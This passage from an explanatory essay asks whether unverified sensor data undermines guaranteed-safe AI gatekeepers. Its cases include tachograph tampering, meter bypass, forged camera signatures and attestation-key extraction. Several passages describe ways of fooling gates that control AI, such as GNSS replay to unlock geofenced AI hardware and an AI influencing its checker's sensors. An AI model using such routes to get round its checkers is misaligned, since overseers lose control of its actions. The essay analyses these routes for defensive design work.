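The number of offenders caught depends on how many there are and how likely each one is to be caught. Six convictions could mean 12 offenders if inspectors catch half of them, or 600 if they catch 1%. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between types of fraud, because a missing chart is much easier to notice than a switch inside a cable.

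Changes in enforcement can also alter the figures. In March 2018, Britain began to allow on-the-spot fines for past offences found in a driver's or truck's records. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, the number of fines rose nearly tenfold, but this doesn't mean that drivers broke the rules ten times as often.

People familiar with the British industry estimated in 1998 that 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally. At some operators linked to persistent offenders, inspectors who looked closely found signs of past tampering on 20–40% of vehicles. That range doesn't apply to all trucks, because these operators were not a random sample and some of the signs, such as a damaged seal, can have innocent causes.

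Random inspections give better evidence. If inspectors examine 1,000 randomly chosen trucks and confirm illegal devices in 20, at least 2% of those trucks had one, though inspectors may have missed others. No comparable fraud statistics exist for paper and digital tachographs. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that officials thought they spotted unrealistic journeys about as often as before the switch to digital, but found it harder to locate the devices responsible. It concludes that going digital was not an improvement overall and that more enforcement was needed.

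### A second source of motion

A 2009 EU law banned devices that alter tachograph data, including before the data is encrypted, and required member states to check for them. Trucks registered from 2012 also needed a second source of motion data, so a driver who puts the gearbox sensor in a simulator has to falsify the second source too.

Smart tachographs, which new vehicles have needed since 15 June 2019, add a satellite receiver. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires the recording unit to compare the satellite speed with the gearbox speed at least every ten seconds, which gives at least 30 differences over five minutes. The unit discards the largest 20% and averages the rest. If this average stays above 10 km/h for five minutes of uninterrupted movement, the unit records a motion conflict.

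Discarding the largest differences prevents brief satellite errors from causing false alarms, but it can also make the test miss a short manipulation. Whether the test detects a longer one depends on how much it changes the measured speed. If a truck travels at 80 km/h and its gearbox sensor reads 20% low, the difference is 16 km/h and the unit records a conflict. If the sensor reads only 10% low, the difference is 8 km/h and the unit doesn't record a conflict.

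*Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* reports road tests of this comparison in vehicles fitted with satellite receivers and readers for the vehicle's own speed data. It concludes that the method copes with data gaps, delays between the two sources and simple manipulations such as scaling the speed. Under the rule's arithmetic, however, the method can't catch very small speed reductions. The study also concludes that an attacker now has to falsify both sources at the same time and consistently.

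Comparing the recorded distance with the known length of a whole journey can reveal small under-readings. Dundee and Southampton are about 800 km apart by road, so a tachograph that records 600 km for the trip must be wrong. A sensor that reads 10% low would under-record the same trip by 80 km. Anderson found that inspectors detected tampering mostly through checks like this, rather than by finding the tampering device. Smart tachographs make these checks easier because they record the truck's position at the start and end of each working day and after every three hours of driving.

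The satellite signal can be false or missing. Jamming disables the speed comparison, which does not run when the receiver has no position. A 2021 EU regulation made authenticated Galileo messages mandatory for smart tachographs, but according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the service was still in public testing when the new tachographs were due. Newly registered vehicles have needed the final version of the tachograph, which uses this authentication, since 24 December 2025, according to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026). The authentication makes forged satellite messages harder to use, but it does not cover the signals' arrival times.

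As with cameras and radar, a second sensor of a different kind helps because it shares fewer weaknesses with the first. A magnet at the gearbox could affect two identical sensors there, but it doesn't change the satellite signals.

The speed comparison takes five minutes, which is acceptable for a record that an inspector may read weeks later but too slow for a checker that controls the brakes. A truck at 90 km/h covers 7.5 km in that time.

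### When the false speed reaches an actuator

A tachograph is mainly a recorder, but on many trucks it also sends the speed signal to the speed limiter, which restricts the engine when the truck reaches its maximum speed. A signal that reads too low is therefore immediately dangerous. If the limiter is set to 90 km/h and the signal reads 20% low, the truck can reach 112.5 km/h. At the same braking rate, it needs 56% more distance to stop from that speed than from 90 km/h.

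Authentication helps the speed limiter only if the limiter uses the authenticated data. Anderson examined one early digital unit whose sensor sent both plain and encrypted pulses. The tachograph used the encrypted pulses, but the limiter had access only to the plain ones. Someone could have slowed the signal to the limiter while the tachograph kept an accurate, authenticated record of the speeding.

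If the gearbox signal also feeds braking or gear control, tampering can disturb those systems too. This danger may not discourage drivers, although some people have hoped it would. On one truck, disabling the tachograph also disabled the anti-lock brakes because they shared a fuse, and many drivers did it anyway.

### Prepayment electricity meters

A prepayment meter supplies electricity until the customer's credit runs out. To add credit, the customer buys a token, often a 20-digit number, and types it into the meter. The token contains an encrypted instruction such as "add 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to meter 12345". Because the meter switches the supply on or off, it is also a simple gate that acts on authenticated messages.

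Anderson worked on the design of these tokens for South Africa, which connected millions of homes to the grid in the 1990s. By December 2019, there were 68 million meters using the resulting standard in 98 countries. In early systems, each shop's vending machine held a master key, called a vend key, for the neighbourhood. The key for a particular meter was

meter key = the meter's number, encrypted with the vend key.

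A token for one meter therefore didn't work in another. Each token was also unique, so a meter could reject one it had already accepted. Criminals could still steal a vending machine and use it to sell valid tokens, which is one reason utilities moved the keys to central servers.

The encryption held up well, and the serious failures had other causes. One model went to maximum credit whenever the supply voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Once residents discovered this, they caused voltage drops on purpose, which credited every meter of that model in the neighbourhood. The manufacturer had to withdraw 100,000 meters and replace their software, and it nearly went bankrupt. Nobody had found the fault earlier because the test standards, written for richer countries with steadier supplies, did not include a fall in voltage.

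Another meter model checked for reuse only against the last token it had accepted, so a customer could alternate between two genuine old tokens indefinitely. These faults are easier to fix than a false gearbox because a better program or circuit removes them.

### Electricity that never passes the meter

Bypass wiring is harder to deal with because it gives some of the current a path around the meter. The meter correctly measures the current that passes through it but misses the rest, so encrypting its readings doesn't help.

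Utilities look for this with a second physical measurement. A feeder meter measures the electricity going to a group of perhaps 30 homes, and the utility compares that total with the electricity sold to those homes as tokens. The two totals should roughly agree after subtracting cable losses from the feeder reading.

*Monitoring and Metering* calls the difference between the feeder meter reading and token sales a noisy signal, because customers hoard tokens and meter readers misreport reading times. Suppose 30 homes each use 10 kWh a day, or 9,000 kWh a month, and one home bypasses its meter for half of its use. The missing amount is 150 kWh a month, or 1.7% of the total. Reading the feeder meter a day late adds 300 kWh, twice as much. If ten households each buy 50 kWh more than they use that month, the extra 500 kWh in sales hides the theft.

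Comparing totals over a year makes the theft easier to detect, because it grows to 1,800 kWh while a reading that is one day late still adds only 300 kWh, and customers eventually use the tokens they hoard. But errors in the estimated cable losses also accumulate. If that estimate is wrong by 2% of the electricity supplied, the error over a year is 2,160 kWh, more than the theft.

Smart meters, which send their readings to the utility by radio or through the power cables, can reduce the timing errors because the utility can read every meter in the group at about the same moment. The Italian company ENEL began installing them in 2001, mainly because of power theft. Gangsters had threatened staff who went to disconnect customers for not paying, and smart meters let the company switch those customers to prepayment remotely. However, an attacker who gains control of the central system could use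 the same remote switch to cut off many homes at once.

Even with perfect timing, a feeder meter shows only that electricity is missing somewhere in the group, so the utility still has to send someone to inspect the wiring.

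## Cameras that sign their images

Strangers need to be able to verify a news photograph, so camera makers use digital signatures that anyone can check. With a truck's motion sensor, only the paired recording unit needs to verify the data. Camera makers built their signatures for news and evidence, but a machine could use the same kind on the frames it steers by.

### How the signature works

A signing camera keeps a private key in protected hardware, usually a security chip that never releases it. Each picture then goes through five steps:

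1. The camera computes a hash of the image and its metadata, such as the capture time and lens settings. The hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. The security chip signs the hash with the private key.
3. The camera stores the signature in the file with a *key certificate*, in which an authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine camera. (This is unrelated to the safety certificates that a checker examines.)
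4. A viewer's software hashes the image again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.
5. The software checks who signed the key certificate, and who vouched for that signer, until it reaches an authority it already trusts.

Most manufacturers follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In the standard's terms, the camera makes "assertions" about the picture and signs a "claim" that covers them. C2PA keeps a list of trusted authorities, open to any organisation that meets its requirements (C2PA, 2025).

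C2PA also certifies products at two assurance levels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Level 2 has stricter security requirements than Level 1. The key certificate includes the level, so a viewer's software can read it.

Leica introduced the M11-P in October 2023. The forum user carlseibert (2023) welcomed it in *Content Authenticity Imitative* as the first real camera that could sign its images. Five Sony models could sign video by October 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025), but Sony's service for individual photographers, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, covered only still images as of December 2026. Canon (2026) began offering C2PA signing as a paid option on the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II in May 2026.

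Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo taken with their own camera app, which has reached Level 2 (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Apple's iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, announced in September 2026, use Apple's own system instead of C2PA.

### Extracted keys

Canon had sold an earlier system called Original Data Security. In November 2010, the Moscow company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera and could use it to sign any image (*Canon Original Data Security System Compromised*, 2010). Canon's checking software accepted manipulated images as original. The system had held a Common Criteria security certificate since August 2007, according to the database sec-certs.

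Once a camera's signing key leaks, a forger can sign fake images without the camera, and those signatures are indistinguishable from genuine ones. Newer designs therefore create the key inside the chip. Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each of Apple's new sensors generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key.

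### Genuine cameras that sign false images

Keeping a camera's signing key secret doesn't prevent forgery if someone else can choose what the camera signs. Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6III on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack then used a flaw in one of its shooting modes to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September, suspended its C2PA service, and later that month revoked every certificate it had issued.

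The revocation was only partly effective. Cameras that already held a key certificate could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default, and they rejected the forgeries only after Horshack turned that check on.

Level 2 doesn't rule out this kind of attack either. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any signed claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026) that someone who controls an Android phone's operating system can get an AI-generated image signed as a Pixel Camera photo without extracting the key.

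### Photographs of screens

Pointing a genuine camera at a screen is much easier. The camera correctly signs the image it captured, and every check succeeds. Gregory calls this a common attack, and Horshack's first experiment with the Nikon flaw also used a photo of a screenshot. Developers objected that Apple's system is open to the same attack, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens.

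Digital Camera World's *Social feeds are being flooded by AI fakes* reports that Sony's cameras record depth information along with the signature. Depth can help expose a photograph of a screen, because every point on a flat monitor facing the camera from half a metre away is at nearly the same distance, whereas a real street extends from a few metres to hundreds. But it can't expose a staged scene, because actors and props are three-dimensional too. Depth is also harder to use in a car, which can't reject an image of a flat surface as a news agency can, because the surface might be the back of a lorry.

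Deceiving a system is harder when several sensors record at the same moment. Someone who puts a screen in front of a car's camera must also produce matching lidar echoes and make the picture turn whenever the car's gyroscope registers a turn. Comparing the sensors requires signatures that cover the time of each reading, because genuine camera and lidar readings taken at different moments can disagree.

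Revocation limits the damage once someone has discovered a forgery. Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). This helps a newspaper, which can withdraw a picture a week later, but it can't undo a movement an actuator has already made. Revocation can only protect a controller from later frames, and only if the checker has an up-to-date revocation list.

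### Signing inside the sensor

In most signing cameras, software processes the pixels before the security chip signs the result. Apple (2026) points out that an attacker can inject false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the image before the chip signs it.

The iPhone 18 Pro's main sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, in a mode that prevents the sensor's firmware from changing them. A security chip signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting, and a factory record links the sensor and the security chip to the same phone.

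Apple's servers later check the signatures, process the raw pixels into a viewable picture, and sign the result. *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes a neural network that also scores whether the data have the physical characteristics of real sensor output. This score is an estimate, unlike the signature check, which either passes or fails.

*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chip with separate parts that record a signal, continuously hash pieces of the recording and sign the hashes. The system uploads the signed hashes to a trusted public repository, such as a blockchain. The prototype, made with 180-nanometre technology, recorded voltages from heart muscle cells. It shows that one chip can do all three steps, but not that the design could keep up with video.

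An ordinary signing camera adds its signature after the data have passed through the transducer, digitizer, internal connection and processing software. The new chip signs the data before they leave the sensor, so an attacker can no longer exploit the connection or the software. The transducer still comes before the signature, so the chip would also sign a false voltage applied to its electrodes. In PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), Cardes says that manipulating the data would require a physical attack on the chip, but this is true only of data the chip has already recorded.

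Other designs protect the signal even earlier. *ISEW* (2025) adds a watermark before the digitizer and reports detection rates above 85% under various attacks on a 64 × 64 pixel array. At 85%, a controller that rejected every frame without a recognisable watermark would lose about one frame in seven. In *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging*, Udoy, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) encrypt the value inside each pixel, before it reaches any wire.

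### Attested processors

A controller needs the distance that a neural network calculates from the pixels, but the sensor's signature doesn't cover that distance. Many proposals for signed sensor data therefore run the calculation on an attested processor, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the running program. In a version that C2PA describes, the attestation can also include a hash of the program's data.

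*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two physical attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys from Intel server systems. Each needed about $1,000 of equipment, and WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. With the keys, the researchers forged attestations that passed Intel's standard verification. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their protections cover, and software updates can't fix the weakness in existing processors.

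Unlike a guarded data centre, a car may stand unattended on the street all night, and its owner may be the attacker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that having several operators run the same program helps, because one honest operator can expose a false result. This helps less inside one car, where a person who can reach one processor can probably reach the others.

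The two attacks tapped the connection between the processor and its separate memory. A sensor that keeps its key and working memory on one chip has no such connection to tap, although other physical attacks may still work. The sensor signs only the raw data, so the neural network's output would need separate protection.

### What a controller needs from a signed frame

If the key is safe and nobody can feed the camera false data, a signed frame shows which device produced it. Phones deliberately withhold this information so that nobody can link two photos to one phone. The Pixel 10 uses each key for only one photo, and Apple puts the same signature on every finished reference image. A car's checker, however, has to know that a frame came from the car's own front camera, not just any genuine camera, and that requires pairing, as in truck tachographs.

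The frame must also be recent. Apple guarantees that a photo was taken between two time stamps, but a phone collects a new earlier time stamp only every 15 minutes on average. A car at 20 m/s travels 18 km in that time. Canon takes the capture time from the camera's internal clock and doesn't guarantee that the time is right.

A checker can instead send the camera a new random number for each frame and require the signature to cover it. If the reply arrives within 50 milliseconds, the signature is at most 50 milliseconds old. The pixels could still be older, because compromised software might attach the new number to an old picture. A sensor that signs internally can prevent this by starting each exposure only after the number arrives.

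The signature also doesn't show where the camera was pointing. If a knock turns the camera by three degrees, an object 20 m ahead appears about 1 m to the side, and the signature remains valid. A fresh frame from a correctly aimed camera may still show mud, glare or a screen instead of the road, and the neural network may misread a clear image.

Signing also has to be fast enough. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames a second, each with 2 million pixels of 12 bits. Each frame is 3 MB, so the sensor must hash 90 MB and make 30 signatures every second, and the checker must hash the same amount. The sensor can hash pixels as it reads them out, but it can't sign the frame until it has read the last one.

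For a control loop, the delay matters as much as the rate. In the earlier braking example, a car moving at 20 m/s had 3 m to spare. The car travels 0.2 m for every 10 milliseconds spent on signing, sending and checking, so a delay of 150 milliseconds uses up the entire margin. Signing 30 frames as one group would reduce the work, but the first frame would wait about a second for its signature, while the car travels nearly 20 m.

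A message authentication code, like the tags in Galileo's messages, is usually much faster to compute than a digital signature. *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes one for an image sensor. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge it, which makes it useless for news photographs. It works in a car because only the checker needs the key there, and the safety argument already relies on the checker being trustworthy.

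With a single hash, the checker must also read the whole frame. The race car's controller could submit only the lidar points that supported its command, because the sensor's signature covered each point individually. A camera could allow something similar by dividing each frame into tiles and signing a list of their hashes. The controller might then leave out a tile that shows a pedestrian, so the checker would have to require every tile that covers the lane.

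## Whether unverified perception defeats guaranteed-safe AI for physical action

A checker can confirm that a signed frame came from the right camera and covers the whole lane, but not that it shows what is really on the road. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that this kind of gap defeats the approach wherever an AI acts on the physical world. Their argument has five steps:

1. A proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.
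2. Its conclusion applies to the machine now only if the machine's present state meets the proof's conditions.
3. The checker learns that state from sensors.
4. An attacker, a fault or bad weather can make the sensors report a state that meets the conditions when the true state does not.
5. A valid proof can therefore accompany a harmful action, and a better proof does not help.

Each step of the argument is correct, and the dispute is over how much the conclusion rules out. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. In this scenario the AI doesn't need to prove one, because the theorem is true and only its premise is false.

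They also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. Without the state premise, nobody can prove that the braking car will stop in time, because a sensor can read 28 m when the obstacle is 20 m away. By their own argument, engineers should expect a capable attacker to target the sensors.

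### The critics' versions

Andrew Dickson makes the broadest version of this objection. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework, quotes and answers it. Dickson argues that a guarantee about the physical world needs detailed and complete data about initial conditions, which nobody has for most serious threats. He points out that formally verifying landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover proved nothing about the physical process of landing. The Schiaparelli lander crashed even though its software was following its designers' rules when it released the parachute 3.7 km above Mars.

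Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the particular machine in front of them, whose circuits may contain a defect or a back door.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

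A gate can still be progress even if it moves the problem elsewhere. In the race car described earlier, the gate replaced trust in a large controller with trust in a tiny checker. The car still depended on its lidar, as it had before. Another objection in the talk is that neural networks are far too large to verify. This matters less for a gate, because the checker examines the proposed command and not the network that produced it.

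Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Perfect sensors would not make it complete. Young's proposed remedy, safety bounds that physics enforces whatever state the software is in, is still relevant to sensors.

A physical limit can remove part of the state premise. The race car's checker, for example, assumed the car's maximum speed instead of measuring its actual speed. This approach requires larger safety margins. A car that can reach 30 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² would need 90 m of clear road even at walking pace, and the distance to the obstacle would still have to come from a sensor.

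### Proving that sensors are valid

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated the problem when they called for "provably valid sensors". They warn that someone could hack a single video camera and alter its stream, and they suggest checking several sensors against each other. They want a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor information, and eventually signatures and checkable proofs that attest to the state of a physical system with extremely high confidence.

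Verifying perception is a research goal, and the methods proposed for it only weaken the assumption that sensor data is correct. Comparing sensors still requires assuming a limit on how many are wrong, and signing a reading does not make it accurate.

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose devices that use sensors, such as those for temperature, magnetic fields and acceleration, to detect tampering and then erase their cryptographic keys. This protects against someone who opens a camera to steal its key, but not against someone who puts a screen in front of the lens, because nothing happens to the camera. They acknowledge that an attacker could also trigger such defences on purpose to disable the device.

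One of their suggested applications is a "geofenced" AI, which would run only on hardware in permitted places. A GPS module would measure the hardware's location. But the replay attack described earlier makes a receiver compute the position where the attacker recorded the signals. Signals recorded in a permitted city could therefore unlock hardware 8,000 km away. Relaying them would add a delay of at least 27 milliseconds, far less than the roughly 30 seconds that Galileo's message authentication allows. An independent clock accurate to a millisecond would expose this relay, but not one from an antenna within about 300 km of the hardware.

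Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a stricter approach. They grade world models from Level 0, which has no explicit model, to Level 5, where the safety specification must hold in every possible world. A system can mix levels, and they say designers may want to model sensors at Level 5 while accepting less rigour for social phenomena.

Designers might achieve Level 5 for some properties of a sensor's software, but not for the accuracy of its readings. The claim that a lidar's readings are always within 2 m of the truth fails at Level 5 because, in some possible world, someone is shining a laser into the lidar. A checker that allowed for every possible world would have to allow for an obstacle at any distance, whatever the lidar reported, so it could never let the car move. This would remove the state premise but make the sensor useless. To get any information from the lidar, designers have to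 exclude some possible worlds, which brings the state premise back.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing alone, because test results also depend on often unstated assumptions about the sensors. Writing the premise down lets a regulator challenge it but does not make it more likely to be true.

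They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This argument is less convincing for sensors, because an attacker needs only one false reading that passes the check, while the designers' model has to cover every way of producing one.

### Wider sets, monitors and fallbacks

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson's demand for complete data about initial conditions with sound overapproximation. A model can be accurate without being exact, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model needs only bounds on the initial conditions. Robust certificates are based on this idea.

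The limits still have to be correct. Suppose a tank warms by at most 0.5 degrees a minute and its thermometer reads 30 degrees, accurate to within 2. After 20 minutes, the tank should be no hotter than 42 degrees. But if the thermometer has slipped out of the liquid and the tank is really at 45 degrees, it could reach 55.

According to the same reply, critics present a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance of overheating. Engineers can often support such a limit with data for ordinary noise and random faults. But attacks have no stable rate, so the proved limit would apply only if nobody attacked the sensors.

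A model may also have no proved error bound. The reply cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. A monitor could compare the real ball's movement with the simulation, and a backup controller could take over if the two diverged.

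Such a monitor allows a weaker premise about the sensors, because it misses only errors that are consistent with the model. Slow drifts and carefully chosen false signals can be consistent with it, as the earlier sections showed. The backup controller also needs a response that is safe in the true state, and must start it in time.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, but that may be enough. In a design called black-box simplex, an advanced controller runs the machine as long as a simpler baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to check the next couple of steps, and if they would take the machine beyond recovery, the baseline controller takes over.

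This helps with modelling errors that accumulate over time, but not if the estimate of the *present* state is wrong. In the first braking example, the car needs 40 m to stop. Two more steps of a tenth of a second add 4 m, so a distance reading of 50 m still passes the check. If the obstacle is really 35 m away, the car can no longer stop in time. Frequent checks limit the effect of a brief error, but not of a sustained attack.

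To match a proof to a machine, the reply suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This would weaken Dickson's objection about hidden defects but not remove it, because somebody still has to establish that the hardware is sound. Ammann still lists the problem as a research challenge in 2026. Even if the proof is matched to the right machine, the sensor's input can be false, as with the genuine tachograph sensor inside an imitation gearbox.

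If an AI can influence what its checker's sensors measure, designers have to treat it as a possible attacker on those sensors as well as an untrusted author of proofs.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Supporters of provable safety have offered Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an example of a proof that works for physical machines among people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye introduced it in the 2017 paper mentioned earlier. RSS defines what a car must do to avoid *causing* an accident. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

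gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40.4 m. In the model, cars never collide if they all follow the rules.

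In a 2024 exchange, a supporter claimed that cars following these rules would have accidents only if their sensors were incorrect. A critic rejected this as obviously false because the road might be more slippery than expected, the software might misread the road layout, and real pedestrians do not follow the rules. The supporter then changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents, added conditions about how other people behave, and relabelled the cars as provably safe "modulo assumptions".

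The critic was right about the original claim, because on ice b may be far below 4 m/s² even when every sensor is accurate. The narrower claim is defensible, but it still depends on the state estimate being correct. If the sensors measure the speed of the car in front as 20 m/s when it is 15 m/s, the safe gap is 51.3 m, and a car that keeps 40.4 m is almost 11 m too close.

The supporter proposed handling ordinary sensor failures with known failure rates, error detection and redundancy. For deliberate attacks, the supporter compared a disguised stop sign to a missing one, pointing out that nobody blames a driver when a vandal removes the sign. That comparison may settle who is responsible, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the lidar misses during an attack. A certificate that is supposed to prevent collisions therefore has to cover attacks, regardless of who is at fault.

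Another participant doubted that a gate could be strict enough for a proof and still let a car drive well. Suppose a child might step out from behind a parked van 5 m ahead. A car with a half-second response time that brakes at 8 m/s² would have to stay below 21 km/h to stop in time. The van hides the child even from working sensors, so a certificate that covered every state consistent with their readings would have to include a child behind every parked van, and the car would have to slow down for each one. RSS permits more practical speeds by limiting which pedestrian behaviour a car has to expect.

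Tom Dietterich, whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also quotes, argues from problems like these that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know. The reply is that designers can specify which states a particular machine must avoid, without defining safety in general, and can choose settings they understand well enough to model.

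### How much a device has to sense

The objection does not apply equally to every device, because some gates need almost no information about the outside world.

| Device | What the checker has to know | Where it gets this |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware that needs a regular supply of digital tokens | Whether each token is valid and unused | Messages and memory |
| DNA synthesizer that refuses listed sequences | The requested sequence | Memory |
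| AI hardware with an expiry date | The time | A clock |
| AI hardware restricted to one country | Its location | A satellite receiver |
| Car following another car | The gap and both speeds | Cameras, radar, lidar and wheel sensors |
| Drone flying near people | Its own movement, the wind, and where people are and may go | Several kinds of sensor, plus predictions |

A DNA synthesizer's checker can read the requested sequence exactly because it is already in memory. A laser or a false satellite signal does not change it. The proof still assumes that the list used for checking is complete enough and that the machine makes the requested sequence, but it does not require an estimate of a changing scene.

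The dispute over synthesizers is therefore mostly about the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving DNA safe for humans is far beyond current science, because nobody knows what much of human genetic material does. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a narrower goal, synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

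A proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* falls between these two. It would model how each protein encoded by a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and according to the reply, the larger biosecurity system it would belong to is too hard for current capabilities. The difficulty is in the biology, not the sensors.

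A clock is a much simpler premise than a view of a street, because engineers only have to bound the error in one number. If the clock in a piece of AI hardware runs 1% slow, a one-year expiry date comes less than four days late. The clock still needs protection, since someone who can stop it can postpone the date indefinitely.

A drone near people is at the other extreme. Its checker has to account for people its sensors cannot detect and movements they have not yet made. The operator can make the task easier by changing the setting, for example by flying the drone in a fenced area with nobody in it, though someone still has to make sure the area is empty. The checker then mainly needs the drone's position, and netting strong enough to stop the drone could contain it even if that position was wrong.

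The objection therefore defeats an unconditional guarantee for any machine that must perceive its surroundings to act safely, but not gates that rely on messages and memory or guarantees that depend on a stated error bound. The usefulness of a conditional guarantee depends on the evidence for that bound, and this evidence is still weak for a car or drone in public.

According to the reply to the critics, the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and best suited to areas with solid scientific models, such as electrical grids and supply chains. But good physical models do not make the measurements trustworthy. Stuxnet attacked a plant whose engineers understood its physics well, and replayed false pressure readings to the plant's control program.

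### Machine-made proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that no AI could yet fully automate the proofs they needed. The objection that such proofs are too hard to find is now much weaker.

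AI's ability to help find proofs does not affect the objection about sensors. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help in this way and argued that modelling and specification were the harder work. Unlike the axioms of pure mathematics, the distance and speed used to prove that a car can stop have to be measured, and extra computing power for the proof does not make those measurements more accurate.

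Rapid progress in AI has also changed Safeguarded AI, the programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up to develop this approach. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

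In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine-learning capabilities for this workflow, saying it now expected many of them to arrive soon by default (ARIA, 2025). According to Ammann, the programme moved the £18 million set aside for the phase into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann has since succeeded David Dalrymple as the programme's leader.

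The first applications are in cybersecurity. Under Ammann, the programme is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Much of the relevant state in these projects is inside the computer, where a checker can read it directly. The projects can show whether AI makes verification easy, but they do not test whether a checker can rely on camera data.

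ARIA still intends to model and verify systems that combine computers with physical machinery. Ammann describes extending formal models from software to physical dynamics, random environments and learned components, and using run-time monitoring to compare observations with the model. These tools would help engineers state the premise precisely and detect some cases where it is false.

The closest physical demonstrations described earlier are small, and their researchers chose the conditions under which the state premise would hold. The race car's designers trusted its lidar, the four-legged robot's error bound covered the errors the researchers added, and the drone's filter relied on a limit on the number of sensors giving false readings. In a more demanding test, an independent team would attack the sensors without telling the designers how, while separate instruments recorded the machine's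 true state.
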